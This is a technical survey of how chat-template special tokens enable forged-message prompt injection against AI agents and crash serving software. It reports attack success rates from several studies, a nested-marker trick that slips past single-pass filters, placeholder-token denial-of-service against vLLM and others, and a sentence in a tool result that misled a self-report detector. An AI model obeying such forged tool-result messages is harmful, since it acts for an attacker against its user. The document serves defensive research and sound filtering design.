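A new model can come with a new template. In the archived guide, OpenAI counts four extra tokens per message for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and three for the June version, and calls such counts "an estimate, not a timeless guarantee". If a provider filters with a fixed list of strings, the filter can miss markers introduced by a new template. For example, a list written for ChatML would miss Harmony's markers, which have different names.

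The model's name may stay the same after the change, because an undated name can later refer to a newer version. The code in the same guide prints a warning that "gpt-3.5-turbo" may update over time. A tester should therefore request a dated version where the provider offers one, and record it with the result.

A new tokenizer can turn a special token into ordinary text, as may have happened to Claude's old speaker names, so a test result can change even if the provider's filter stays the same.

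Zhu and colleagues note that most large platforms have retired the raw-text completion endpoint, and that one older attack therefore no longer works on those platforms.

Finally, a provider can change its server software without releasing anything new. The developer whose requests failed with the special-token error had seen them work days before. Rerunning a small set of saved requests every month and after every model release would catch many such changes.

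## How much filtering protects against forged messages

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out tasks for a user. These tools often return text written by strangers. An attacker can send an email that imitates the end of the tool result and the start of a new message from the user or the system. If the imitation works, the agent follows the attacker's instruction as if it came from the user or the system.

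Encoding special tokens as text keeps the reserved IDs out of a forged message, but the model still receives every character. The protection therefore depends on how much the model relies on the IDs rather than the text. In published tests, this encoding stopped most forged messages on some models and almost none on others.

### What an attacker gains by imitating the template

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much imitating a model's chat template helps an attacker. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks in simulated apps while some of the tool results contain an attacker's instruction. Six open-weight models carried out the instruction in 5.18% of cases on average when it was plain text, and in 32.05% when it was wrapped in each model's own chat template. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that tests only how the agent reacts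 to one poisoned tool result, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

The effect varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 1.0% to 17.2% for Llama 4. On InjecAgent, Grok-2's rate barely changed, from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues point out that Grok-2's template has only weak markers between roles.

They also attacked three closed models using templates from open models. The success rate rose from 6.4% to 40.1% on GPT-4o with the gpt-oss template, but only from 8.2% to 10.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the template of Google's open Gemma 3.

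None of this shows how much a filter would help. Chang and colleagues reached every model through a hosted API, so they could not see whether the servers parsed the markers as special tokens or encoded them as ordinary text. The 32.05% figure may well be an average over both cases.

In a follow-up test, Zhan and colleagues replaced the template's characters with similar-looking Unicode characters. Success on their Qwen3 model fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for plain text. But they note that the replacement changed both the text and the token IDs, so the test can't show which change mattered.

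### The same text with different token IDs

In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues published an experiment that does separate them. They ran open models on their own machines and gave the models token IDs directly. Each prompt contained a tool result with a forged block that closed the result, opened a system message containing the attacker's instruction, and opened a new user message. An attack succeeded if the model's next output called the attacker's tool.

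They used 400 InjecAgent cases for each of two attack types. In "direct harm" cases, the attacker wants the agent to call a harmful tool, and in "data stealing" cases, to pass on the user's data. Each case came in several versions:

- **Reserved IDs.** The forged markers reach the model as special tokens.
- **Ordinary tokens.** The text is identical, but each marker reaches the model as several ordinary tokens.
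- **Length control.** The markers keep their reserved IDs, and ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are split until the prompt is as long as the version with ordinary tokens.
- **Plain labels.** The attacker writes "System:" and similar words instead of markers.

The length control rules out an effect of the longer prompt. Zhan and colleagues define the gap as

gap = success with reserved IDs − success with ordinary tokens,

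and take the first number from the length control. On GLM-4.5, for example, the gap for direct harm is 71.1 − 11.1 = 60 percentage points. The table gives the direct-harm results as percentages, with the gap in points.

| Model | Reserved IDs (length control) | Ordinary tokens | Plain labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
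| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |

Across both attack types, the gap was 39 to 66 points on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS. The extra tokens explain almost none of it, since they changed success by at most 1.7 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, forged markers encoded as text did worse than plain labels, so an attacker facing a filter would have done better with the labels. Still, the attack on Llama-3.1 succeeded in about 40% of cases even without the special-token IDs.

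Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a gap of 8 points for direct harm and close to zero for data stealing, so a filter would have left most of the attack intact. When Zhan and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning before it acted, success with ordinary tokens dropped from 75.3% to 35.8%, success with reserved IDs rose slightly, and the gap grew to 50 points. Their explanation is that the reserved ID directly signals a new message, whereas without it the model has to infer from the text that one has begun. Qwen3-32B behaved similarly, with a gap of about 18 points with reasoning and 35 without, so a filter is less useful for both models when they reason.

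Two further experiments support the idea that models learn to treat the reserved IDs as a signal. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions in a chat. All three favored the attacker's tool more when the markers had reserved IDs, but only after this training.

In the other experiment, they changed only the vector at each marker, which is the list of numbers that represents the token to the model. The attack on Llama-3.1 succeeded in 98.2% of cases with the original vector and 96.1% with the vector of a different special token, so it doesn't require the exact marker. It succeeded in only 58.4% of cases with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces.

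On AgentDojo, where the attacks succeeded less often to begin with, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. Percentage points can understate the benefit when few attacks succeed. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, encoding the markers as text lowered the success rate on Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%. That is a drop of only 16 points, but it prevented about 70% of the successful attacks.

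Ordinary tokens can sometimes work in place of the special tokens that a filter removes, so these gaps overstate how much filtering protects against an attacker who adapts.

An outsider cannot repeat the experiment through an API that accepts only strings, because the server's tokenizer assigns the token IDs and normally assigns the same IDs to the same string. A provider could run the comparison on its own servers by sending the same prompts with special-token parsing switched on and off.

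### Why an earlier test found no effect

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* that special tokens hardly matter. Most of the paper describes an automated search for forged templates, but it also includes a small test on Qwen3-8B. They selected cases in which their attack worked and a plain instruction failed, then altered the markers and measured the probability that the model would produce the attacker's tool call.

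| Change to the template | Probability of the attacker's tool call |
|---|---|
| None | 100.00% |
| Markers split into single characters | 99.99% |
| Angle brackets written as HTML codes | 46.29% |
| Brackets removed | 0.05% |
| Whole template removed | 0.00% |

Removing the brackets stopped the attack but splitting the markers did not, so Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like tags.

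Zhan and colleagues blame a measure that was already near its ceiling. On their own Qwen3-8B cases, it fell by a similar 0.14 points, but the same way of splitting lowered the share of successful attacks by 54 points. On Llama-3.1, the probability started a little lower and fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. The gap also remained when they selected cases as Deng and colleagues had.

In the version that Zhan and colleagues used, the prompt already contains the start of a tool call, so the probability measures only which tool the model names next. In a normal run, the model might not start a tool call at all. The probability can therefore stay near 100% while half of the attacks stop working. Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of generating the call itself, so the replication may not be exact, but the ceiling explanation is convincing for both versions.

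Deng and colleagues were largely right about Qwen3-8B, where the text of the markers accounts for most of the attack's effect as long as the model can reason. But they mistakenly generalized from one model and a saturated measure, so their result is not a good reason to leave special tokens unfiltered.

### Imitation markers on closed models

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues reported that forged messages still work on recent closed models. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo's workspace suite, which involves things like email and calendars.

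In the control, the user asked for the first task and then for the attacker's task. In the injection, the user asked only for the first task, and a tool result contained a forged conversation in which the user seemed to request the attacker's task. The table shows how often each model carried out the attacker's task.

| Model | Injection | Control | Injection as a share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
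| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63% |

The control matters because many of the attacker's tasks look suspicious, and a model may refuse them even when the real user asks. GPT-5.4 obeyed the forged user 47.8% of the time, almost as often as it obeyed the real one. The result above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error.

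Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler test in which the attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's, so that models had less reason to refuse them. In that test, the forged conversation succeeded in at least 98.5% of cases on five of the six models and in 72.5% on the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The threat model was permissive because the attacker could put any text into a tool result and the software did not escape any characters. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a data format that escapes some characters. With YAML, the attack still reached 86.6% of the control on GPT-5.4, but it never succeeded on Claude Opus 5. When Edelman and colleagues switched to JSON and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the attack reached 82.6% of the control on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Claude Opus 5. The format of a tool result can therefore make an attack harder, but escaping alone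 is not a reliable defense.

These results have two weaknesses as evidence about filtering. Edelman and colleagues assumed that the services encoded the forged markers as text, but did not check. They also do not report results for the same attack without markers, so the table can't show how much the markers contributed. A forged conversation imitates both the template and users' writing style, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that style can outweigh role tags.

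A separate experiment tried to distinguish the two influences by asking models whether a given snippet came from a tool. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than fake markers did. Fake markers also fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. The results varied with the wording of the question, so they are only a rough guide to how an agent would behave.

Training a model to resist injected instructions is a common defense, but on the same question it worked only against the kind of attack used in training. Before this training, the open model Qwen3.5-27B gave the wrong answer every time, whether the attack used misleading content or imitated Qwen's own markers. After Edelman and colleagues trained it on misleading content, it answered correctly on every new example of that kind but still failed every time against fake markers. Training on fake markers worked on new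 fake markers but did nothing against misleading content.

### How far the results conflict

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that Zhan and colleagues found the attack less effective without real special tokens, but say it still works on modern models "when implemented correctly". The two papers measured different things, so their findings conflict less than this suggests.

| | Zhan and colleagues | Edelman and colleagues |
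|---|---|---|
| Models in the main test | Four open-weight families | Six closed models |
| Forged text | A system message with an instruction | A conversation between user and assistant |
| Baseline | The same text with reserved IDs | The same request from the real user |
| What the result measures | How much the reserved IDs add | How close a forgery comes to a real request |

Filtering special tokens can make forged messages much less effective without stopping them entirely. On Llama-3.1, removing the reserved token IDs lowered the attack's success rate by 58 percentage points, but the forged message still worked in about 40% of cases.

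The wording of the forgery explains part of the difference. Zhan and colleagues tried two other forged blocks, one of which contained an assistant's reply followed by a new user message. On Qwen3-8B, that block succeeded in about 94% of cases with or without reserved IDs, which is close to what Edelman and colleagues saw with a similar design. But on Llama-3.1, success was still about 55 percentage points higher with reserved IDs for this block and 62 points higher for the other, so a better forgery does not make up for the missing IDs on every model.

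The control figures also suggest roughly how much filtering can achieve on the closed models. If GPT-5.4 received the forged markers as ordinary text, real special tokens would probably not have made the forgery much more successful, because a genuine request succeeded only 2 points more often. On Claude Sonnet 5 the difference was 22 points, so a filter could matter more there. Filtering could have a larger effect than these differences suggest, because a forged conversation can be more persuasive than a simple request.

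A third experiment by Yang and colleagues helps explain why the benefit varies so much. They gave five open models a simple task, such as deciding whether a review was positive, and added an instruction to the user's text to reply with a certain code. Without markers, the instruction worked in 62.4% of cases on average. When it followed a forged user message, it worked in 92.8% of cases with the markers encoded as ordinary text and 99.9% with them parsed as special tokens. The text of the markers therefore raised the attacker's success rate by about 30 percentage points, and the reserved IDs added only about 7 more. With a differently worded instruction, the IDs gave the attacker no advantage.

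Yang and colleagues then added a warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's text as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table gives the attack's success with this warning.

| Model | No markers | Markers encoded as text | Markers parsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
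| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

On Llama-3.1 and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly every undisguised instruction, but a forged message with real special tokens got past it almost every time. Filtering cut the attack's success by about half on Llama-3.1 and by three quarters on Ministral. Neither the warning nor the filter helped on gpt-oss-20b.

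Both papers tested Llama-3.1-8B. The reserved IDs added 0.3 points in the first experiment by Yang and colleagues, 48 points once the system message contained the warning, and 58 points in the direct-harm test by Zhan and colleagues, where the forgery was in a tool result. The first figure is probably small because a model already expects instructions in a user's message, so a forged second user message adds little authority. The IDs matter more when the model has some reason to distrust the text around them. A filter is therefore likely to help most in combination with other defenses, and a test in which the model obeys everything anyway is a poor measure of its value.

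Forged tool results show the same pattern. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.8-27B, encoding the markers as text lowered the attack's success rate from 66.2% to 14.5% without the warning, and from 53.4% to 0.7% with it.

Encoding markers as text can also help an attacker. Without the warning, forged system messages succeeded in 46.9% of cases on average when the tokenizer parsed the markers, and in 68.0% when it encoded them as text. Yang and colleagues explain that in the second case the forged text stays inside the user's real message. An attacker who expects a filter could choose forged system messages for this reason, so a provider should test several kinds of forgery, not only the one its filter handles best.

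### Detecting forged messages inside the model

Since some forged messages survive filtering, Edelman and colleagues also propose a way to detect them. A provider's software can always identify which tokens came from a tool. If the model internally represents some of those tokens as coming from the user, the tool result probably contains a forged message.

The first detection method was to ask the model who had sent a passage. This caught every forged message in the test until the tool result included a sentence telling the model how to answer. The detection rate then fell to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

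The second method Edelman and colleagues used was linear probes, which estimate from the model's hidden states whether each token belongs to a tool result. They trained the probes on conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens. Random text contains no hint about who wrote it, so the probes presumably had to learn how the model represents the role itself. The training data included no attacks.

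The method scores a tool result by its most suspicious token, so an attacker can't hide a forged message by surrounding it with harmless text. That would be possible if the method averaged the token scores. The probes still caught every forged message containing the sentence that defeated the first method.

In a larger test on the same two open models, the probes caught more than 99% of the attacks with no false alarms. They did better than both probes trained directly on examples of attacks and the best of more than 100 probes modeled on those in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Edelman and colleagues counted only attacks that had succeeded against the model at least once in eight attempts, which is reasonable for a detector meant to catch attacks that the model fails to resist.

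The clean part of the test had 2,156 runs and conversations. By the rule of 3/n, seeing no false alarms in that many independent trials is still compatible with a false alarm rate of about 0.14%. That rate could be a nuisance for an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day. Real traffic may also contain more confusing material than the test did, such as chat logs or documentation about chat templates.

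A detector's usefulness also depends on how much text is removed when it raises an alarm. Chang and colleagues tested two existing detectors of injected instructions, which work on the text alone. Both made attacks less successful, but they removed the entire tool result after each alarm, so the agent often could not finish the user's task. A probe that scores individual tokens could in principle let the provider remove only the suspicious passage, though Edelman and colleagues tested detection but not removal.

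The probes can detect only text that the model assigns to the wrong role, so they miss an injected instruction that the model follows while correctly treating it as part of a tool result. Only the provider can run them on a proprietary model. It could run them alongside a filter, and they might reveal when the filter fails. In one example from Edelman and colleagues, the probe also reacted to user and assistant text inside a tool result when the markers around it were real special tokens.

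## Crashes caused by unfiltered tokens

A forged message works only if it misleads the model, but other special tokens can do damage sooner because the serving software also reads them. The best-documented cases involve tokens that stand for an image or a video. When a user typed one as text and the server parsed it as a special token, the server looked for a missing file, which crashed several systems.

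### Looking for a picture that was never sent

In a model that accepts images, placeholder tokens mark where an image belongs, and the server fills those places with vectors computed from the file. The server also assigns every token a position. Text tokens are numbered in order, but some models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, number the parts of an image by row and column. In an example from AWS, a sequence of 280 tokens has a highest position of only 39 because the image's tokens form a grid and share row and column numbers.

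The server needs the grid's size to do this, and it gets the size from the file. The faulty code in vLLM counted pictures and videos by their placeholder tokens but took their sizes from the attached files. For each placeholder, it looked up the next entry in the list of sizes, which works only if there are no more placeholders than files. If a user typed one placeholder and attached nothing, the code tried to read the first entry of an empty list and stopped with an error. Comparing the two counts beforehand would have let the server return an ordinary error message instead of crashing.

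### CVE-2026-44222 in vLLM

The fault is listed as CVE-2026-44222 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public register of software flaws. GitHub's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026) described it on May 5, 2026, and the official record, MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), followed on May 12. The fault affects vLLM versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0. A server is at risk only if it runs a model that accepts images or video and calculates positions in this way.

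According to GitHub's advisory, a single text-only request reproduced the fault on vLLM 0.10.0 with a small Qwen2.5-VL model. The server returned HTTP status 500, a general internal error. In some deployments, the worker process running the model also shut down, reducing capacity until someone restarted it by hand.

The severity ratings disagree. The text of GitHub's advisory calls the severity high, but GitHub's score is 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives 7.5, which counts as high. NVD's *FKIE_CVE-2026-44222* (2026) shows both calculations:

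| | GitHub | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges an attacker needs | Low | None |
| Exploitability | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Impact | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Score (roughly the sum) | 6.5 | 7.5 |

NVD and GitHub both treat the flaw as easy to exploit over a network and able to take a service down, but not as able to expose or change data. Their scores differ only because GitHub assumes the attacker needs some kind of account and NVD doesn't. NVD's assumption fits a server that anyone can reach, and according to GitHub's own text, the attack needs no authentication. GitHub's score suits a commercial host that gives each customer a key. Red Hat's *vLLM* (2026) also rates the flaw high. A note that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to MITRE's record on May 13 lists no known exploitation.

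GitHub's advisory links the fix to an entry in vLLM's issue tracker but doesn't explain it. vLLM's release notes for version 0.20.0 list only one security fix, for an unrelated flaw. However, their list of model changes includes a new position calculation for three more families of vision models, which starts from the media in the request. AWS describes a calculation of this kind. It goes through the attached media instead of the placeholders, so a placeholder typed without a file doesn't trigger a lookup.

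This is probably how vLLM fixed the fault. If so, version 0.20.0 prevents the crash without filtering anything. The tokenizer can still turn the typed string into its reserved ID. Four months after the advisory, Zhan and colleagues still described vLLM as parsing special tokens in tool results. A host that has installed the update may therefore be safe from this crash but still vulnerable to forged messages.

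### The Black Hat talk

GitHub credits the discovery to Pengyu Ding and Ziteng Xu, security researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group. They presented it at Black Hat Europe, a security conference in London with talks scheduled for December 10 and 11, 2025 (Black Hat, 2025). *Token Injection*, the slides by Ding, Xu and colleagues for the talk, covers three serving systems. In each case, the input was text containing a media placeholder, with no file attached.

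| Serving system | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Qwen2.5-VL | One request crashed the engine |
| TensorRT-LLM, made by NVIDIA | Qwen2.5-VL | The first request corrupted the server's state and the second crashed the GPU worker |
| Ollama, often used to run models on personal computers | Gemma 3 | One request made the program access memory outside its bounds, and it crashed |

The abstract of *Token Injection* (Black Hat, 2025) adds three more serving systems: SGLang, MLX and Hugging Face's TGI. It also lists six affected commercial platforms: NVIDIA NIM, Google Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, Hugging Face, Meta AI and OpenRouter. The slides add a seventh, SiliconFlow. For some affected systems, the slides report a denial of service (DoS) only for the user who sent the request, rather than a crash of the entire engine.

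Ding and colleagues reported the fault to Google in July 2025 and to the others in August. Their slides give these responses:

| Recipient | Status at the time of the talk |
|---|---|
| Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft | Fixed |
| vLLM | Fixed |
| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face TGI, Ollama | No response |
| MLX | "Not a vulnerability" |
| Meta | "Self-Dos" |

NVIDIA appears twice, probably because it fixed its commercial platform but did not answer the report about its open-source TensorRT-LLM. Meta's answer seems to mean that attackers could disrupt only their own sessions. The answer from MLX, Apple's framework for its own chips, is defensible if only the computer's owner can send requests, but it would be a poor answer for a server with many customers.

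Ding and colleagues listed vLLM as fixed in December 2025, but version 0.20.0 did not come out until the following spring, and OSV's version-by-version list, *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), marks test releases as late as 0.19.2 as affected. vLLM may have repaired the code for Qwen's models first and for other models later, which would match the release notes. Or the advisory may use a cautious range. The safe assumption for an operator is that any version older than 0.20.0 needs an update.

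### The search for leaks between users

Ding and colleagues also built a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of generated inputs and checks for faults, to search for ways to read or manipulate other users' conversations. They found none. In their slides, they describe this as a failure to find "low hanging fruit" and recommend deeper research, because the fuzzer had access only to the servers' replies and not to what happened inside them.

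*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer that monitors signals from inside the server, such as memory use, and varies the timing of many overlapping requests. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, and the developers have confirmed 10. One was in the cache where a server keeps intermediate results for reuse. A request could pick up stale data from another user's request, and the response could then present a wrong value copied from that data as correct.

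Those faults came from unlucky overlaps between valid requests, not from special tokens. The work therefore shows that isolation between users can fail on these systems, but it doesn't show that a user can cause such a failure by typing a special token.

### What the crashes reveal about filtering

The crashes are good evidence that the open-source systems, in the versions tested in 2025, parsed at least some special tokens from user text. For vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, the slides include the code that failed, which searches the input for the reserved IDs of media tokens. If the tokenizer had encoded the typed string as text, the search would have found nothing and the server would have responded normally. Rejecting, stripping or rewriting the string would also have prevented the crash.

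The slides also show that vLLM writes the placeholder for a real video into the prompt as a string, so the tokenizer cannot distinguish it from the same string typed by a user.

The evidence is weaker for the commercial platforms because their code is private. Parsing is still the most likely explanation, since the same kind of input crashed open-source software that many hosts use. But a server might also search the raw text for the placeholder's name and fail before the tokenizer runs. It is also unclear from the word "fixed" whether Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft added a filter or only made the lookup safe.

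These crashes don't show how the same services treated role markers, because a host could remove the markers that open and close a message but miss those for pictures. The audit by Yang and colleagues makes it likely that a host with default settings parsed both kinds, but a crash caused by a picture placeholder adds little evidence for this. The abstract also mentions "chat interruption and context pollution" as effects of special tokens, but all three case studies in the slides are about crashes.

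The crashes are also very weak evidence about the providers' own closed models. The case studies used only Qwen and Gemma, open-weight models whose special tokens are public. Vertex AI offers open-weight models alongside Google's Gemini, and Azure AI Foundry offers them alongside OpenAI's models, but Google and OpenAI can run their closed models on quite different software. The talk therefore doesn't prove that the Gemini API or OpenAI's API parses special tokens.

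### Why a server error is a bad test

Testing for parsing by sending a placeholder without a file and checking whether the server returns an error could cause harm, and the result would be hard to interpret.

Ordinary input can also cause the same error. In *IndexError*, a post on vLLM's forum, a user running Qwen2.5-VL got "list index out of range" after sending an ordinary picture, while text alone worked. Other valid requests can crash a server too. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-44223* describes a vLLM flaw, also fixed in version 0.20.0, that let a single request with a common setting for discouraging repetition crash a server that used a particular method to speed up generation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54234* (2026) reports that overlapping, valid requests could cause a GPU failure in vLLM.

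Even a working filter may cause a status 500 error if the host has set its tokenizer to raise an error on special-token strings and the server does not handle that error properly. The tester then cannot tell from the status code alone whether the service rejected the string or parsed it as a special token and crashed.

Crashes can also be hard to trace because they may come after the request that caused them. On TensorRT-LLM, the first request caused the fault, but the worker crashed on the second. A tester who sent the placeholder and then a look-alike control could easily blame the look-alike. The GPU error in the slides comes with a warning that such errors may appear later, during an unrelated operation. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar delay in SGLang, where the server could keep answering other requests normally before it crashed.

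A normal reply is also weak evidence of filtering. The service may run an updated server that parses the placeholder harmlessly, or a text-only model that gives the string no special meaning. Faults can also stay hidden. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined five serving systems and found that more than 35% of bugs had symptoms other than a crash, such as unexpected output or a server that hangs.

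On a shared service, the test can also cut off other users. Ding and colleagues note that one running copy of a serving program may handle hundreds of users. If its engine crashes, their requests fail too, and a worker that needs a manual restart can stay down for hours at night. Many client programs automatically repeat a request after a status 500, so a tester who makes one request may send the placeholder three times, perhaps to three different workers. Repeating this test twenty or more times, as is done to make other tests reliable, would amount to an attack.

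Researchers can study the fault by installing an older version of vLLM on an isolated machine. A customer who only wants to know whether a host is exposed can ask the host which serving program and version it runs.

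## How a provider can filter special tokens and check the filter

A provider can check its filter directly by reading the token IDs that reach its model, instead of inferring the filter's behavior from replies and token counts. It also has to choose a filtering method, and the four methods differ most in how they affect honest users' text.

### What each method costs

Suppose a developer's script stops reading its input too early. The developer pastes this line into a chat and asks what is wrong:

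`if piece == "<|pebble|>": break`

Suppose a developer asks for help with a line of code that compares `piece` to a special token in quotation marks and breaks if they match. A service that rejects special tokens returns an error, and the developer has to disguise the string to get help. A service that strips them sends the model `if piece == "": break`, and the model will probably answer that the script stops at the first empty string, which is not the developer's problem. If the service inserts an invisible character into the string, the model may still answer the right question, but any code it copies into its answer can contain that character too. The comparison would then never match, and the developer could not see why. A service that encodes the string as ordinary text passes the line to the model unchanged.

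| Method | How a special token can still get through | Effect on the user's text | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting | The provider's list of strings is incomplete | None of it arrives | Harmless requests fail |
| Stripping | The list is incomplete, or a deletion creates a new match | Characters vanish without notice | The model may answer a different question |
| Rewriting | The list is incomplete | Small changes, sometimes invisible | Copied code can break |
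| Encoding as text | The tokenizer's setting does not cover the token | None | The model can still read the marker's spelling |

Rejecting input that contains a marker is easy to build, and an honest user learns that something went wrong. It is a poor choice for agents, because anyone who can put a marker on a web page could stop every agent that reads the page. It suits short fields such as a user's name, where someone who means no harm is very unlikely to enter a marker.

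Encoding special-token strings in user input as ordinary text is the best default, although some forged messages still work when encoded this way. Rejecting input that contains the strings, or stripping them out, keeps the exact spelling from the model, but an attacker can still send a slightly different spelling.

### Why one pass of deletion is not enough

Suppose a filter deletes `<|pebble|>` and a user types this:

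`<|peb<|pebble|>ble|>`

If a user puts one marker inside another, the filter deletes the inner one and the text on either side joins to form a new marker. A filter that goes through the text only once has already passed that point, so the new marker reaches the tokenizer. If the filter checks for several markers in turn, deleting one can also form another that it checked for earlier.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense against prompt injection for applications that combine a developer's instruction with data from untrusted sources. Its front end separates the two parts with five reserved tokens, and its model is trained to follow only the instruction. Before adding those tokens, the front end deletes their written names from the data. Because a deletion can join the text around it into another token name, the front end repeats the deletions until a full pass changes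 nothing. The loop always ends, because every pass that changes the text also shortens it.

Stripping markers repeatedly can be slow. A user could nest 100,000 copies of a ten-character marker in a message of a million characters, and each pass would remove only the innermost one. A provider that strips should limit the number of passes and reject any text that is still changing at the limit. Replacing each marker with a space also works, as long as no marker contains a space, because the text on either side can't join to form a new marker.

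StruQ's filter also deletes every double hash mark. Chen and colleagues found that without this rule, attackers had some success using hash marks in place of a reserved token. But the rule also damages ordinary text, because Markdown uses a double hash for headings. StruQ hardly changed answer quality on a benchmark of 805 tasks. The score went from 67.2% to 67.6% on a Llama model and from 80.0% to 78.7% on a Mistral model. However, only 208 of the tasks had a separate data part for the filter to alter, so these results are weak evidence of how the filter affects documents full of headings or code.

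Chen and colleagues also attacked their own system with nine near-miss versions of the delimiters, which changed details such as the capitalization, the number of hash marks or a single letter. On the undefended models, the best version succeeded in 96% of cases, as often as the exact delimiters did. With StruQ, it succeeded in 1%. The filter looks for exact strings, so the training and the reserved tokens probably account for most of the drop. A stronger attack, which used the model's internal gradients to search for effective text, still succeeded in more than half of cases.

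### Encoding the content before adding reserved IDs

The safest order of work never lets the tokenizer confuse content with structure:

1. Take the content of each message separately.
2. Encode it with a tokenizer that cannot produce reserved IDs.
3. Add the template's markers directly as reserved IDs.
4. Send the joined IDs to the model without turning them back into text.

The common alternative is to write the whole conversation as one string and tokenize that. The IDs from Willison's Phi-3 example show the difference. Suppose a user's entire message is the string of the assistant marker, and let dots stand for the other tokens:

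```
Content encoded separately:  ... 529 29989 465 22137 29989 29958 ... 32001
Everything in one string:    ... 32001 ... 32001
```

The last 32001 on each line is the template's own marker, which opens the reply. On the second line, the user's marker has the same ID.

Mistral's newer tokenizers follow the safer order. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, takes a similar approach, with separate functions for encoding special tokens and text.

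Zhan and colleagues built an encoder of this kind for existing open models. It uses a copy of the model's tokenizer that omits the step that matches special-token strings but is otherwise unchanged. They warn against the shortcut of calling the tokenizer's innermost algorithm directly, because this also skips the text preparation and so drops leading spaces, discards some accents and returns nothing for emoji. Testing only with markers made of plain letters and punctuation would not reveal these errors.

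Removing the matching step isn't enough for some models. In Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, the IDs of five tool markers lie inside the base vocabulary, so the ordinary algorithm could still produce them. Zhan and colleagues instead split the text into the fewest tokens possible without using a reserved ID. Such a split always exists because the vocabulary has a token for every single byte.

Encoding the pieces separately can change how text is split into tokens where two pieces meet. In 120 test prompts for each of two models, this added at most one token on Qwen3-8B and none on Llama-3.1-8B. The encoder left every token unchanged in 545 ordinary tool results from AgentDojo. An agent completed 69.0% of harmless tasks with the encoder and 64.9% without it. This difference is almost certainly noise, because the model receives the same tokens for the tool results on such tasks either way.

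Most published chat templates output strings rather than tokens, so a provider may have to adapt one. The provider can replace each message's content with a random placeholder, run the template, and split the output at the placeholders. It then tokenizes the template's pieces with special-token parsing on and the real content with parsing off. Templates that trim or rearrange content need extra care.

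A provider must not turn the finished token IDs back into text and tokenize that text again. Zhan and colleagues point out that the characters of a split marker would then merge back into its reserved ID.

### Settings and their defaults

The two most common tokenizer libraries handle special-token strings differently by default. Hugging Face's Transformers parses them as special tokens, while OpenAI's tiktoken raises an error.

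| Software | Setting or function | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | `split_special_tokens` | False | True encodes special tokens as text |
| Transformers | `add_special_tokens` | True | Adds tokens such as a start marker; does not filter typed ones |
| tiktoken | `allowed_special` | Empty | Parses the special tokens listed |
| tiktoken | `disallowed_special` | All not allowed | Raises an error for the special tokens listed |
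| tiktoken | `encode_ordinary` | (a function) | Encodes all special tokens as text |

The `split_special_tokens` setting, which Willison dates to August 2023, is False by default, according to *Tokenizer*, Hugging Face's current documentation page for Transformers. Willison suggested that `apply_chat_template`, the function that turns a list of messages into a prompt, was a better option, but he wanted confirmation that it handled the problem correctly. Yang and colleagues' audit has since shown that it usually doesn't.

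Switching on `split_special_tokens` for a whole rendered conversation also splits the template's own markers, so the model would receive a conversation without any real boundaries. The setting works only on content that the server encodes separately from the markers.

In their Black Hat slides, Ding and colleagues report that almost no open models use this protection and that serving programs fail to start when it is on. They don't explain why. One possibility is that a server for image models looks for its own placeholder tokens at startup and can't find them because the protection has split them.

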